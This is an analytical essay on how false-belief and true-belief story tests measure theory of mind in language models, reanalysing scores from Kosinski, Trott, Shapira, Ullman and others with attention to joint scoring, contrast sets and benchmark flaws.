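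Changing "in" to "on" makes similar demands on the reader. Ullman accepts that a failure on this version may come from trouble understanding scenes, spatial relations, minds, or several of these. His phone call version requires the reader to assume that people carry out their plans. Kosinski's three controls require less of the reader, who has to assume that John was paying attention when Mark moved the cat in front of him. Trott and colleagues avoid the need for that assumption by writing that Sean "watches". The question about Mark may be the least demanding, because Mark moved the cat himself.

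The harder stories are still worth keeping, because people constantly infer what others know from what those others can see, and a model that can't do so lacks a useful ability. A test that includes both the transparent-container story and the one in which John is present can also separate two explanations for failure. If a model fails only the transparent-container story, the problem is more likely to be its understanding of seeing and containers. If it fails both, the original-place rule is a much better explanation.

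### Contrast sets

Researchers who evaluate language models on other tasks use the same method and call it "contrast sets". In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out that test sets often have systematic gaps, which let a simple rule do well. In one well-known set of sentence pairs, for example, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear when the second sentence follows from the first, but often appear when the second contradicts the first. A model can use those words as a cue without understanding either sentence. A test set made only of false-belief stories also has a gap, because it leaves out every situation in which the character is right.

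Their remedy is for the people who built the test to go back and make small edits to its examples, usually ones that change the correct answer. If a caption correctly describes two dogs facing each other in a picture, changing "two" to "three" makes it false and leaves nearly everything else alone. More formally, let x be an original example with correct answer y. A contrast set is a sample of edited examples x′, with correct answers y′, such that

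d(x, x′) < ε, usually with y′ ≠ y

where d is the distance between the two texts and ε is some small limit. Gardner and colleagues leave the distance to expert judgement. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every example in the set right, which is a joint score. They built contrast sets for ten existing datasets, and models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. The work is manageable, at about a person-week for 1,000 examples in many cases.

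The cat stories show that an edit rules out a particular rule when it makes that rule's answer differ from the correct one, whether or not the correct answer changes. Reversing the story changes the correct answer, but the original-place rule's answer changes with it, so the edit doesn't rule out that rule. When Mark puts the cat back, the correct answer stays the same, but the answer given by "name the place where the cat is not" changes, so the edit rules out that rule. A test writer therefore needs some idea of which rules to worry about before choosing the edits.

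Gardner and colleagues distinguish contrast sets, whose edits change the correct answer, from adversarial examples, whose edits change a model's answer but not the correct one. They also advise against checking each edit on a model while writing the set, because this biases the set towards that model's quirks. Ullman's stories change the correct answer too, but he aimed them at GPT-3.5, and it got all four of his published alterations of the cat story wrong. These failures are good evidence that the model has a weakness, but little evidence of how common it is. Ullman chose not to provide a program for generating more stories, reasoning that a future model could train on the output and pass without learning the principle.

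Ideally, a test is released with its contrast set, before researchers draw conclusions from the scores. Kosinski's false-belief stories date from August 2021, but he added the true-belief versions in 2023, after reviewers had commented and the first results were public.

Failing a contrast set shows that a model doesn't follow the correct boundary between the answers, but passing even a careful one doesn't show that it does, because nobody can write every possible variant. A model could pass all seven columns of the table with one long rule that gives the original place unless John was in the room, got a phone call, could see the cat, or is not the person in the question. But as such a rule gains exceptions for each way a person can learn something, it becomes harder to say how it differs from tracking beliefs.

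## What happens to scores when true-belief stories are included?

In February 2023, Kosinski reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 93% of a set of false-belief tasks. When the study was published in the journal PNAS in 2024, the same model's score was 20%. Between the two versions, Kosinski had added true-belief stories, but he had also corrected the false-belief stories and made each task longer. Those last two changes could account for nearly all of the drop.

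### The set with only false beliefs

The first version of the test had 40 tasks, half of them transfer stories and half unexpected-contents stories. Research assistants who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote the stories from scratch, in case the classic versions were in the models' training data. In every story, the main character ended up with a false belief.

Each task had a story and its reversed version, each followed by three sentences to complete. For the cat story, one sentence was about where the cat really was. Another was about where John thinks it is, and the third was about where he will look for it once he is home. Kosinski added the sentence about looking because he worried that mentioning John's belief outright might suggest that it was wrong. A model had to complete all six sentences correctly to solve the task.

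GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) solved all 20 transfer tasks and 17 of the 20 contents tasks. Its predecessor, davinci-002, solved 70% of the 40 tasks, and much smaller models solved almost none. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in these models as a by-product of their improving language skills.

He did look for simpler explanations. In one check, he shuffled the words of the cat story 10,000 times, and GPT-3.5 completed all three sentences correctly for only 11% of the shuffled versions. This shows that the model's answers didn't depend only on which words appeared in the text. But shuffling also destroys the order of events, and a model following the original-place rule would have trouble with the shuffled stories too, because the rule depends on which place came first.

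In another check, closer to the problem, Kosinski gave the model the cat story one sentence at a time and added two sentences in which the cat changes places while John is still in the room. After John put the cat in the basket, the model gave an 80% probability that he would look for it there. This fell to 10% when Mark moved the cat to the box while John watched, and rose again when John put it back. It stayed high when Mark moved the cat while John was away.

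The 10% is in effect a true-belief result, and a model that always named the original place wouldn't have produced it. But it comes from a single story, and nobody had left the room at that point, so the text contained no phrase like "while John is away" that could mislead the model.

Kosinski also argued more generally that if models pass these tests by exploiting some pattern in language, neither he nor, presumably, the psychologists who designed the tests had noticed it. Psychologists would then have to ask whether people use it too. The original-place rule seems a fairly obvious candidate for such a pattern. But his question about people is reasonable, and Fabricius had been raising a similar doubt about children since 2000.

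### From 90% to 60% to 20%

A revised preprint added GPT-4, which solved 95% of the tasks, and reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90%. Kosinski then corrected the stories on his reviewers' advice and added three true-belief controls to each one. Each task now had eight stories with two questions each, and a model had to answer all sixteen questions correctly to solve it.

Kosinski reports that GPT-3.5 solved 20% of these tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, while models older than GPT-3.5 solved none. In his supplement, he attributes GPT-3.5's drop from 90% to 60% to the corrections and its further drop to 20% to the true-belief controls.

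The 60% covers only the false-belief stories and their reversed versions, so GPT-3.5 lost a third of its score before it answered any true-belief questions. The task had also become shorter, from six answers to four, which should have made it easier.

The drop in GPT-3.5's score on the reworded false-belief transfer stories doesn't fit the idea that it was following the original-place rule all along. A model that followed the rule strictly would have kept its score on these stories whatever their wording. A better explanation is that something in the old wording was helping. It may have been the sentence about John not knowing what had happened, which Kosinski dropped. Putting that sentence back into the corrected stories would be a simple way to find out.

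### How much of the fall comes from asking more questions?

The drop from 60% to 20% may not be due to the true-belief stories alone, because each task also went from needing four answers to sixteen. A longer task lowers a joint score even when the new questions are no harder.

If all questions are equally hard and errors fall at random, a model that solves 60% of four-answer tasks gets about 88% of individual answers right (0.6^(1/4)) and should solve about 13% of sixteen-answer tasks. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the sixteen-answer tasks, slightly more than predicted.

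The same calculation for each version of the test gives the following figures:

| Version of the test | Answers per task | Tasks GPT-3.5 solved | Implied accuracy per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First preprint | 6 | 93% | 98.7% |
| Revised preprint | 6 | 90% | 98.3% |
| Corrected stories, false beliefs only | 4 | 60% | 88.0% |
| Corrected stories with true-belief controls | 16 | 20% | 90.4% |

On these figures, accuracy fell when the stories changed and didn't fall any further when the true-belief controls came in.

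The prediction doesn't depend on the assumption that all questions are equally hard, which is unrealistic because questions about where the cat is are probably easier than questions about John. If GPT-3.5 always got the reality questions right, its accuracy on belief questions would be 77% in the false-belief stories. The number of belief questions per task goes from two to eight, so the predicted score is 0.77⁸, again about 13%.

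Whether errors cluster in particular tasks matters more. If GPT-3.5 got everything right in 60% of the tasks and made errors in the rest, its score would stay at 60% even with longer tasks, and the controls would account for the entire fall to 20%. With no extra difficulty in the controls, the expected score could be anywhere between 13% and 60%, depending on how much the tasks differ from one another.

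A moderate difference in difficulty between tasks is enough to produce the observed score. If the model solved 80% of one half of the tasks and 40% of the other half in the four-answer version, it would average 60%. In the sixteen-answer version, it would solve 0.8⁴ = 41% of the easier half and 0.4⁴ = 3% of the harder half, or 22% overall, which is almost exactly the observed score.

With only 40 tasks, chance also affects the score. A score of 60% is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 74%, which alone widens the 13% prediction to a range of 4% to 30%.

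The fall from 60% to 20% is weak evidence that true-belief stories were harder for GPT-3.5 than false-belief ones. They may have been, but the joint score can't show it. Accuracy for each type of story would show whether they were, but Kosinski reports only how many whole tasks each model solved. He has made the models' responses public, so someone could calculate it.

A model that always named the original place would solve no transfer task with all its controls, and a model that guessed would almost never solve any task. GPT-3.5 solved 20%, so it was doing something better than either on at least some of the stories.

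### GPT-4 and the transfer tasks

GPT-4's overall score fell less, from 95% to 75%, but the entire loss was in the Sally-Anne (transfer) tasks. It solved all 20 of these in the revised preprint and 12 in the final version. It solved 18 of the 20 contents tasks in both versions.

The greater length of the tasks explains GPT-4's 60% score less easily than it explains GPT-3.5's fall. GPT-4 got all 120 answers right on the 20 transfer tasks, which suggests that its accuracy per answer was close to 100%. At 99%, it would have solved 85% of the longer tasks, which require sixteen correct answers each. But a somewhat less accurate model could have been lucky on the transfer tasks. At 97.5% accuracy, it would have had about a 5% chance of getting all 120 answers right, and it would have solved only 67% of the longer tasks, not far from the observed 60%.

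The stories had also changed between the two scores, and the final version tested the June 2023 release of GPT-4, while the earlier score came from the March release. On balance, GPT-4's result seems to be better evidence than GPT-3.5's that the true-belief transfer stories caused real difficulty, but I wouldn't estimate how much.

The comparisons with children also call for some caution. The first preprint put davinci-002's score of 70% at the level of seven-year-olds. The revised preprint put the same score at the level of six-year-olds, because Kosinski had switched to a meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues for the children's scores. The final version puts GPT-4's 75% at the level of six-year-olds.

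Kosinski became more guarded about what the scores mean. The final title no longer mentions theory of mind emerging, and the abstract calls it an "intriguing possibility". In the discussion he imagines building a replica of a human brain one artificial neuron at a time. A single neuron has no theory of mind and the finished replica does, he argues, so the ability must appear somewhere along the way, and he leaves readers to decide whether current models have reached that point. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) took up the question in a letter to the same journal, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*

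### A set that is half true beliefs

Trott and colleagues included true-belief stories in their test from the start. They wanted to know how much of people's ability to reason about beliefs could come from exposure to language alone. GPT-3 was a convenient test case because it was trained on more than 200 billion words, roughly 2,000 times as many as a child has heard by age ten.

Half of their 192 passages have a true belief, and they score each passage separately, which avoids the problem of long tasks.

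Their score for a passage is the log-odds, log p(original place) − log p(new place). If the model splits a place name into several fragments, they add up the fragments' log probabilities. The sign of the score shows which place the model gives a higher probability, and the size shows how large the difference is.

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the log-odds, which should be positive for a false belief and negative for a true one. Trott and colleagues test sensitivity by checking whether the log-odds shift when the character's knowledge changes. Suppose a model gives "box", the original place, a probability of 0.6 and "basket" 0.2 when Sean missed the move, and 0.45 and 0.35 when he watched it. The log-odds fall from 1.10 to 0.25, so the model is sensitive to what Sean saw, and the shift is in the right direction. But "box" is still more probable than "basket" when Sean watched the move,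 so the model gets the true-belief passage wrong.

To test for sensitivity, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the log-odds from the character's knowledge, the wording of the last sentence and the order in which the passage mentions the two places. Removing the character's knowledge from the model made its predictions for GPT-3 clearly worse. GPT-3's accuracy was 74.5%, or 73.4% when it could answer with any word. The smallest versions of GPT-3 did no better than chance.

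The GPT-3 version in this study was davinci-002, which Kosinski also tested. It got 74.5% of the passages in this study right, but it solved 70% of the tasks in Kosinski's first preprint and none in his final version. The zero is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because a task in the final version counted as solved only if all sixteen answers were correct. With 74.5% accuracy on every question, davinci-002 would solve fewer than 1% of those tasks, or about 9% if it never missed a reality question.

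### How people did

Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each person completed one passage and then said where the object had been at the start and at the end. The researchers kept 613 participants, whose accuracy was 82.7%.

Most of the excluded participants (513) had answered at least one of the two location questions wrong. Three quarters of those wrong answers named neither of the two places in the story, which suggests that the participants hadn't read it properly or were bots. With everyone included, accuracy was 55.8%. Among all those who named one of the two places, it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's.

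The researchers had fixed the exclusion rules in advance, and 82.7% is probably the best estimate for attentive readers. Still, the comparison slightly favors people, because GPT-3's 74.5% covers all 192 passages, including the 14% for which it got at least one location question wrong.

Attentive people answered 82.7% of belief questions correctly. If their errors were random and they made no mistakes about reality, they would solve only about 22% of Kosinski's tasks under a joint score, roughly the same as GPT-3.5. Their actual joint score is unknown, because each person read only one passage and a few careless readers may have made most of the errors.

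People were also picking up on something about the character's knowledge that GPT-3's probabilities didn't reflect, a difference that accuracy doesn't capture. When Trott and colleagues predicted people's answers from GPT-3's log-odds for each passage, adding information about what the character had seen improved the predictions.

They describe several ways to interpret GPT-3's partial success. On what they call the duck test view, a model that behaves as though it attributes beliefs does attribute them, though less well than a person does. Someone who thinks language models can't, in principle, attribute beliefs must conclude that the test is flawed. A third view is that the test works for people but not for models, because the two arrive at their answers differently.

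Trott and colleagues don't choose between these, but they favour a suggestion that the philosopher Marta Halina made about animals. If an animal treats closed eyes, a barrier and a turned head alike, as situations in which another animal can't see, a separate rule for each is a less convincing explanation. Kosinski's controls partly apply this idea to models, since John learns the truth by watching in one story and by phone in another. The 192 passages don't, because the character always learns it by watching.

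### Forty-one open models

The earlier test covered only GPT-3, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. In 2026, Trott and colleagues repeated it on 41 open-weight models from five families, including Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2. After correcting for the number of tests, they found that 14 models were sensitive to what the character knew, all in the right direction.

The best model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), got 74.5% of the passages right, the same as GPT-3. The models averaged 56.4%. Because the set has equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief passages, these scores can be converted into F − T, which is how much more often a respondent names the original place when the belief is false than when it is true. The difference is 0.13 for the average model, 0.49 for the best one and 0.65 for people.

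Larger models tended to do better, gaining about 8 percentage points in accuracy for each tenfold increase in size. But in a supplementary test of seven larger models, most with around 70 billion parameters, none beat the previous highest accuracy. All seven were sensitive to what the character knew, and their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. Phrasing the task as a question, which is closer to how people use chatbots, raised the average accuracy of instruction-trained models from 59.4% to 62% but didn't help the best ones.

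These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the results are little evidence of what leading models can do. Trott and colleagues deliberately left out the leading commercial models because companies don't disclose enough about their training to show what a model could have learned from language alone.

### "Thinks" and "looks"

Trott and colleagues found that using "thinks" instead of an action, such as going to get the book, multiplied GPT-3's odds for the original place by about 19 (a log-odds increase of 2.93). This effect was much larger than that of the order of the places. The character's knowledge also made less difference to GPT-3's answers after "thinks" than after the action wording.

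In their 2026 study, Trott and colleagues estimated the effect of "thinks" at a factor of about 2.8 for people, and the median for the 41 models was about 2.9. Larger models tended to show a stronger effect. Language statistics could therefore be enough to explain why people lean towards the original place after "thinks", but not how well they respond to what the character saw.

The higher average accuracy of larger models is compatible with Kouwenhoven and colleagues' finding that these models did worse on true-belief stories. If a larger model gained 30 points on false-belief stories and lost 14 on true-belief stories, for example, its average across the two types would still rise by 8 points.

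Kouwenhoven and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. Training a model to follow instructions made its answers depend less on whether the wording used "thinks" or an action, while further training for step-by-step reasoning made them depend on it more. Both kinds of model were still more accurate overall than models trained only to predict text.

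## Why did one model score 87% on one test set and 21% on another?

Kosinski's original stories had no true-belief partners, so Shapira and colleagues compared them with a different set that already contained some. They gave three OpenAI models the positive-only ToM-k and a mixed set called ToMi′, which consists of 30 stories taken from the computer-generated ToMi. The models scored as follows:

| Model | ToM-k | ToMi′ without second-order questions | ToMi′ with all questions |
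|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 87% | 21% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65% | 48% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 87% | 52% | 20% |

(The model that Kosinski calls GPT-3.5 is text-davinci-003. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a later chat model.)

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the models don't have a general ability to work out what people think. The models may instead recognize the pattern of the Sally-Anne story in ToM-k and use it to answer, which works less well on ToMi′. To show how similar Kosinski's stories are, the researchers compare two of his unexpected-contents stories. The one about the beer bottle labeled "wine" matches the one about a hard drive of audio files labeled "video files" almost phrase by phrase.

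That may be right, but ToM-k and ToMi′ differ in much more than whether they include true beliefs.

### How a program writes a ToMi story

Le, Boureau and Nickel describe the program behind ToMi in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. The program picks a room, an object, two containers and two characters, Sally and Anne, and gives the characters random names. Both characters enter the room, where the object is in the first container.

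The program then decides whether Sally changes rooms once or twice. If she changes rooms once, the program shuffles the two remaining events, Sally leaving and Anne moving the object to the second container. Sally misses the move if she leaves first and sees it if she leaves second. If she changes rooms twice, the program shuffles three events. Sally might leave, come back and watch the move, or leave for another room and miss it. In some stories Anne moves the object and goes out before Sally comes back, so Anne can be wrong about what Sally knows.

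The program then adds deliberate distractions. A third character may enter and leave, and the story may include up to two irrelevant remarks about who loves or hates an object or container. The program tracks every character's beliefs as it writes, and uses this record to sort the stories into true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief ones. It then discards surplus stories so that there are equal numbers of each type.

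Sally leaves the room in every story, including those in which she knows the truth. A model therefore can't get the answer just from whether someone left, as it could with Natalie's two stories. The answer depends on whether Sally left before or after the move.

Shapira and colleagues print an example in which Jackson and Chloe are in a hall and some boots are in a bathtub. Jackson goes to the dining room, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. The story comes with six questions:

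| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Where were the boots at the beginning? | Bathtub |
| Where are the boots really? | Pantry |
| Where will Chloe look for them? | Pantry |
| Where will Jackson look for them? | Bathtub |
| Where does Chloe think Jackson will look? | Bathtub |
| Where does Jackson think Chloe will look? | Bathtub |

The last answer is "bathtub" because Jackson has no reason to think Chloe moved anything. *TimeToM* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the same six questions. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) gives a total of 5,994 questions, which fits 999 stories with six questions each. So every story has two first-order questions, one about each main character.

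One of those characters is always the person who moved the object and therefore knows where it is, so even a false-belief story in ToMi includes a question about a true belief. ToM-k also asks two belief questions about each story, but both are about the same mistaken character and have the same answer.

To make ToMi′, Shapira and colleagues drew 30 ToMi stories at random, and a member of the team rewrote their 180 questions by hand as sentences to complete, like those in ToM-k. This removed the difference in question format between the two sets but left the program-generated stories unchanged.

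### What the 87% covers

The 87% probably includes Kosinski's unexpected-contents tasks, although the comparison is meant to be between two sets of transfer stories. When Shapira and colleagues reran his code on davinci-003, it solved 85% or 90% of the transfer tasks, depending on whether they accepted one correct answer in an unexpected format. Its average over both kinds of task was 85% or 87.5%. No whole number of passes out of 20 transfer tasks gives 87%, but 35 out of 40 gives 87.5%.

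This hardly matters for davinci-003, whose score on the transfer tasks alone is about the same. It could matter for GPT-4, which correctly answered 97.5% of the belief questions on the ToM-k transfer stories in another of the study's experiments. But that experiment used multiple-choice questions and showed the model a solved example first, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

The scoring is a more obvious possible explanation. A model passes a ToMi′ story only if it answers every question correctly, which means four questions without the second-order ones and six with them. If the 87% were the share of individual answers that the model got right, the comparison would be unfair because ToMi′ would be scored more strictly.

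However, Kosinski also scored jointly, with six completions per task. If Shapira and colleagues kept that rule, ToM-k was at least as strict as ToMi′, and davinci-003 made all its errors in five of the 40 tasks, so it got at least 87.5% of the belief answers right. On ToMi′, it got 61.6% of the first-order belief answers right. The difference per answer would then be between 26 and 38 percentage points, which is much less than the 66 points in the table but still large.

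Chance doesn't explain the gap either. Even with so few stories, 35 passes out of 40 suggest a true rate of roughly 74% to 95%. The 21% on ToMi′ looks like 6 passes out of 29, which suggests a rate of roughly 10% to 38%. (With 30 stories, 6 passes would be exactly 20%, so one story seems to have dropped out of the joint scores.)

### Getting one character right and the other wrong

An appendix to the study breaks down the ToMi′ results for two models by question type. The "expected" row below shows what the joint score would be if errors on different questions were independent.

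| | davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Reality questions | 100% | 100% |
| Memory questions | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| First-order belief questions | 61.6% | 73.3% |
| Second-order belief questions | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Joint score without second-order questions, expected | 37% | 48% |
| Joint score without second-order questions, observed | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Joint score with all questions, observed | 10.3% | 17.2% |

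The joint scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo are lower here than in the main table, where they are 48% and 27%. The difference is two or three stories, and Shapira and colleagues don't explain it. The davinci-003 scores match in both places.

Both models nearly always identified correctly where the object was and where it had been, so they could track the plot. Most of their errors were about what the characters believed.

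With the second-order questions left out, davinci-003 passed a story only if it answered both first-order questions correctly, as well as the memory and reality questions. If its errors were independent, it would pass 0.616 × 0.616 × 0.966 × 1 = 37% of the stories, and it would score as low as the observed 20.6% only about one time in twenty.

A joint score of 20.6% is close to the lowest possible with an accuracy of 61.6%, which means 37 correct answers to 60 first-order questions. If the model got one of the two questions right in each of the 30 stories, that would account for 30 correct answers, and the other seven would have to come from stories in which it got both right. Each story in which it got both wrong would require one more in which it got both right. With only six passes, the model can have been wrong about both characters in at most one story, whereas independent errors would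 have produced four or five such stories.

davinci-003 got exactly one of the two characters right in almost every story where it made a first-order error. That would happen if it gave the same place for both characters, because the correct answers differ in a story like Jackson and Chloe's.

Here is how three fixed rules do on the first-order questions:

| Response rule | Chloe, who moved the object | Jackson, if he missed the move | Jackson, if he knows about it | Both right |
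|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the original place | wrong | right | wrong | never |
| Name the current place | right | wrong | right | when Jackson knows |
| Name the current place for the mover and the original place for the other character | right | right | wrong | when Jackson is mistaken |

The original-place rule gets every false-belief story in ToM-k right, but its joint score on ToMi′ is zero because it is always wrong about the mover. It also gets at most half of the first-order questions right. Davinci-003 scored higher than the rule on both measures, so it can't have followed that rule throughout.

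The current-place rule fits davinci-003's scores better. If the second character knew the truth in seven of the 30 stories, the rule would give 30 + 7 = 37 correct first-order answers, the same number davinci-003 got. It would also get about 14 of the 60 second-order questions right, close to davinci-003's 15, because both second-order answers are the original place when the second character has missed the move.

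But always naming the current place doesn't fully explain the results. A model that followed this rule would usually pass the second-order questions in those seven stories too, yet davinci-003 passed only three stories when all the questions were included. Seven is also rather few, since a third of ToMi's stories involve true beliefs and the second character may also know the truth in some of the second-order stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo would need 14 such stories instead of seven, so the two models can't both have followed the rule strictly on the same 30 stories.

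The third rule would explain the first-order scores equally well if the second character was mistaken in only seven stories. It fits the second-order scores less well, because applying it to the person who does the looking would give about 50%. The data are public, so counting how many of the 30 stories leave the second character mistaken would largely settle this.

### Ambiguous rooms and wrong labels

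ToMi also has flaws that could lower the score of a model that tracks beliefs well. Most importantly, its stories often don't make clear which room a container is in. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this affects people.

In one example, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, Oliver moves the object to another container, and the question is where Ethan thinks it is. ToMi always labels the basket as correct. 80% of people agreed when the object was a hat and the new container was a box, but only 20% agreed when the object was an apple and the new container was a pantry. Pantries are usually near kitchens, so people presumably assumed that Ethan would see Oliver put the apple there.

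To get ToMi's answer, a reader has to notice that Oliver is in the front yard, infer that the basket is there too, and conclude that Ethan saw the object in it before he left. The reader also has to know that nobody in ToMi changes rooms unless the text mentions it. Jackson and Chloe's story has the same problem, because Jackson is in the dining room when Chloe moves the boots to a pantry that could well be next to the dining room.

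Sclar and colleagues fixed this by adding a sentence after each mention of a container to specify its room. They also corrected some errors in ToMi's answer key that earlier researchers had found. These affected only second-order questions, so they may have lowered the 10% for davinci-003 but not the 21%. ToMi′ seems to have kept the ambiguous containers, since it uses the same stories as ToMi.

The program's prose is also odd. It uses six sentence templates and produces lines like "The boots is in the bathtub". In many stories the absent character never comes back, so nothing in the story leads up to the question of where they will look. The stories in ToM-k read more like ordinary ones. For example, characters come home and want to play with the cat.

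Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* that ToMi is unclear about what characters perceive and makes heavy demands on memory. They add that it lacks control conditions, which makes it hard to tell why a model fails. Researchers still use it, for instance in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026).

### Why were the false beliefs harder?

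If models answer by matching the Sally-Anne pattern, they should do well on ToMi's false-belief questions and badly on the true-belief ones. Shapira and colleagues found the opposite. On a sample of 400 ToMi questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70% of the time overall but only 46% of the time on false-belief questions, slightly worse than guessing. (The text of the study gives the overall score as 81%, but that is the score of some of the Flan models it also tested.)

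The same happened on the version of ToMi that Sclar and colleagues corrected. These are the scores on first-order questions, with 100 questions of each kind:

| Model | True-belief questions | False-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 75% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 73% |

If davinci-002 always named one of the two places, it named the original place for 25% of the false-belief questions and 25% of the true-belief ones, so its answers didn't depend on what the character knew. The two newer models' answers clearly did depend on what the character knew, but both models still did better on true-belief questions.

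The scores differ partly because ToMi's true-belief questions include all those about the person who moved the object. These are probably easy, because when the text says that Chloe moved the boots to the pantry, a model can connect her name with the pantry without considering what she saw. A good true-belief score on ToMi therefore doesn't show that a model can answer correctly about a character who watched someone else move the object, which the true-belief stories about Natalie and Sean test.

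The order of the text also favors the current place, because the sentence about the move is usually the last to mention a container. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a preference for recent words is one reason models did well on the team's own true-belief contents stories, and the same preference could affect answers here. The ambiguous containers also favor the current place. In the apple story, people who answered wrongly chose the pantry, the current place, so the ambiguity makes false-belief questions harder without affecting true-belief ones. This might be one reason GPT-3.5 Turbo did better on the corrected false-belief questions (66%) than on the originals (46%), although the 66% also excludes second-order questions.

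ToMi's stories also contain fewer hints than ToM-k's. They don't end with a reminder, like the one in the early cat story, that the character doesn't know what happened. The Jackson story says only that he exited the hall. If a model needs such hints to recognize a false-belief story, it will miss many of ToMi's and may name the object's actual location instead.

### The prompt can reverse the result

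The prompt can even change whether true-belief or false-belief questions are harder. Hou and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of two chat models on corrected ToMi questions, once with a direct question and once with an instruction to reason step by step. The true-belief scores below are calculated from their other figures, assuming equal numbers of true-belief and false-belief questions. Sensitivity is again how much more often the model names the original place when the belief is false than when it is true, and bias is how often it names that place overall.

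| Model and prompt | False-belief score | True-belief score | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct | 67% | 54% | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, step by step | 34% | 78% | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4, direct | 25.5% | 91% | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 74% | 62% | 0.36 | 0.56 |

Step-by-step reasoning shifted the two models' answers in opposite directions. GPT-4 gained 49 points on false beliefs and lost 29 on true ones, so most of the change was a shift towards naming the original place, though its sensitivity also more than doubled. GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted towards naming the current place and became less sensitive. Someone who saw only the false-belief scores would conclude that reasoning had greatly improved GPT-4 and made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse.

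Scores also vary between research teams. GPT-4 averaged 78% on first-order questions in Sclar and colleagues' tests and 51% in Hou and colleagues' tests, although both used corrected ToMi stories. The teams used different prompts and probably different versions of GPT-4.

Mixing in true-belief questions doesn't by itself make a test hard, since GPT-4 did far better on BigToM, another mixed set in the same experiments. With the direct prompt, it got 99% of BigToM's false-belief questions right and, by the same arithmetic, about 96% of the true-belief ones. In one BigToM story, a barista fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and the text states that the barista saw the swap. A ToMi reader has to work out who saw what from a list of comings and goings. BigToM also has no second-order questions, and its stories may be easier for GPT-4 because Gandhi and colleagues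 had GPT-4 write them from a template.

The missing true-belief stories in ToM-k therefore can't be the main reason for the gap between 87% and 21%. A model that failed only on true beliefs would have done well on ToMi's false-belief questions, but models tended to do worst on those. The comparison still supports the broader claim that success on ToM-k didn't generalize. Davinci-003 could say where a mistaken character would look when the story resembled the classic Sally-Anne one, but often failed when a program had generated much the same story in flatter prose.

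Measuring what true beliefs add requires comparing versions of the same story that differ only in what the character knows. Shapira and colleagues attempted this in the same study with Adv-CSFB, which adds true-belief and altered versions to Kosinski's stories.

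## What do failures on altered stories show about belief tracking?

Adv-CSFB grew out of a short paper by Ullman, who answered Kosinski's first preprint within the same month. He picked two of the 40 stories, the one about John's cat and one about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and altered each in four ways so that the person the question asks about should know the truth. He gave the altered stories to the version of GPT-3.5 that Kosinski had used (davinci-003), with the same setup, and recorded how likely the model was to complete each sentence with each possible answer.

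These are the results for the cat story. In all four altered versions the right answer is the box.

| Version | "…thinks that the cat is in the" | "…will look for the cat in the" |
|---|---|---|
| Original story (correct: basket) | basket 98% | basket 98% |
| Transparent containers | chest 94%, box 0% | chest 90%, box 2% |
| "On" instead of "in" | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 74%, box 25% |
| Mark phones John | basket 97%, box 0% | basket 94%, box 3% |
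| Question about Mark | basket 99%, box 1% | basket 54%, box 43% |

The model preferred the wrong place all eight times, but the margins varied widely. For the question about Mark, the wrong answer was 99 times as likely as the right one after "thinks" and about 1.3 times as likely after "will look". Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" made an earlier GPT-3 model more likely to favor the original place, so the first column probably shows the effect of that word as well as a failure to follow the story.

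One of the popcorn results is even less stable. When the bag was transparent, the model still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" (95%), but it correctly completed "She loves eating" with "popcorn" (58%, against 36% for "chocolate"). Ullman had first reported a failure on this second prompt too, then discovered that he had typed an extra space before a sentence, which made "chocolate" more likely than "popcorn". Because a stray space can reverse this result, it is weak evidence for or against belief tracking.

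### From eight stories to a test set

Shapira and colleagues wrote up to four altered versions of each of Kosinski's originals to measure how often models fail on such stories. One team member wrote the altered versions and another checked them. The transfer part of the set has 73 stories, 20 original and 53 altered.

| Kind of story | Number of stories | davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (false belief) | 20 | – | 97.5% |
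| Someone tells the character about the move | 12, 15 or 18 | – | 83.3% |
| Question about the other person | 16 | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| "On" instead of "in" | 7 | 71.4% | 0% |
| Transparent containers | 12, 15 or 18 | 66.7% | 0% |

If every story has two scored belief questions, the number of stories of each kind can be worked out from the percentages. A score of 97.5% is 39 out of 40, which fits the 20 originals. The scores on stories about the other person are possible with 8 or 16 stories. A score of 71.4% is possible with 7 or 14, and scores of 83.3% and 66.7% require a multiple of three. Only one combination adds up to 53: 16 stories about the other person, 7 with "on", and 30 split between the remaining two kinds.

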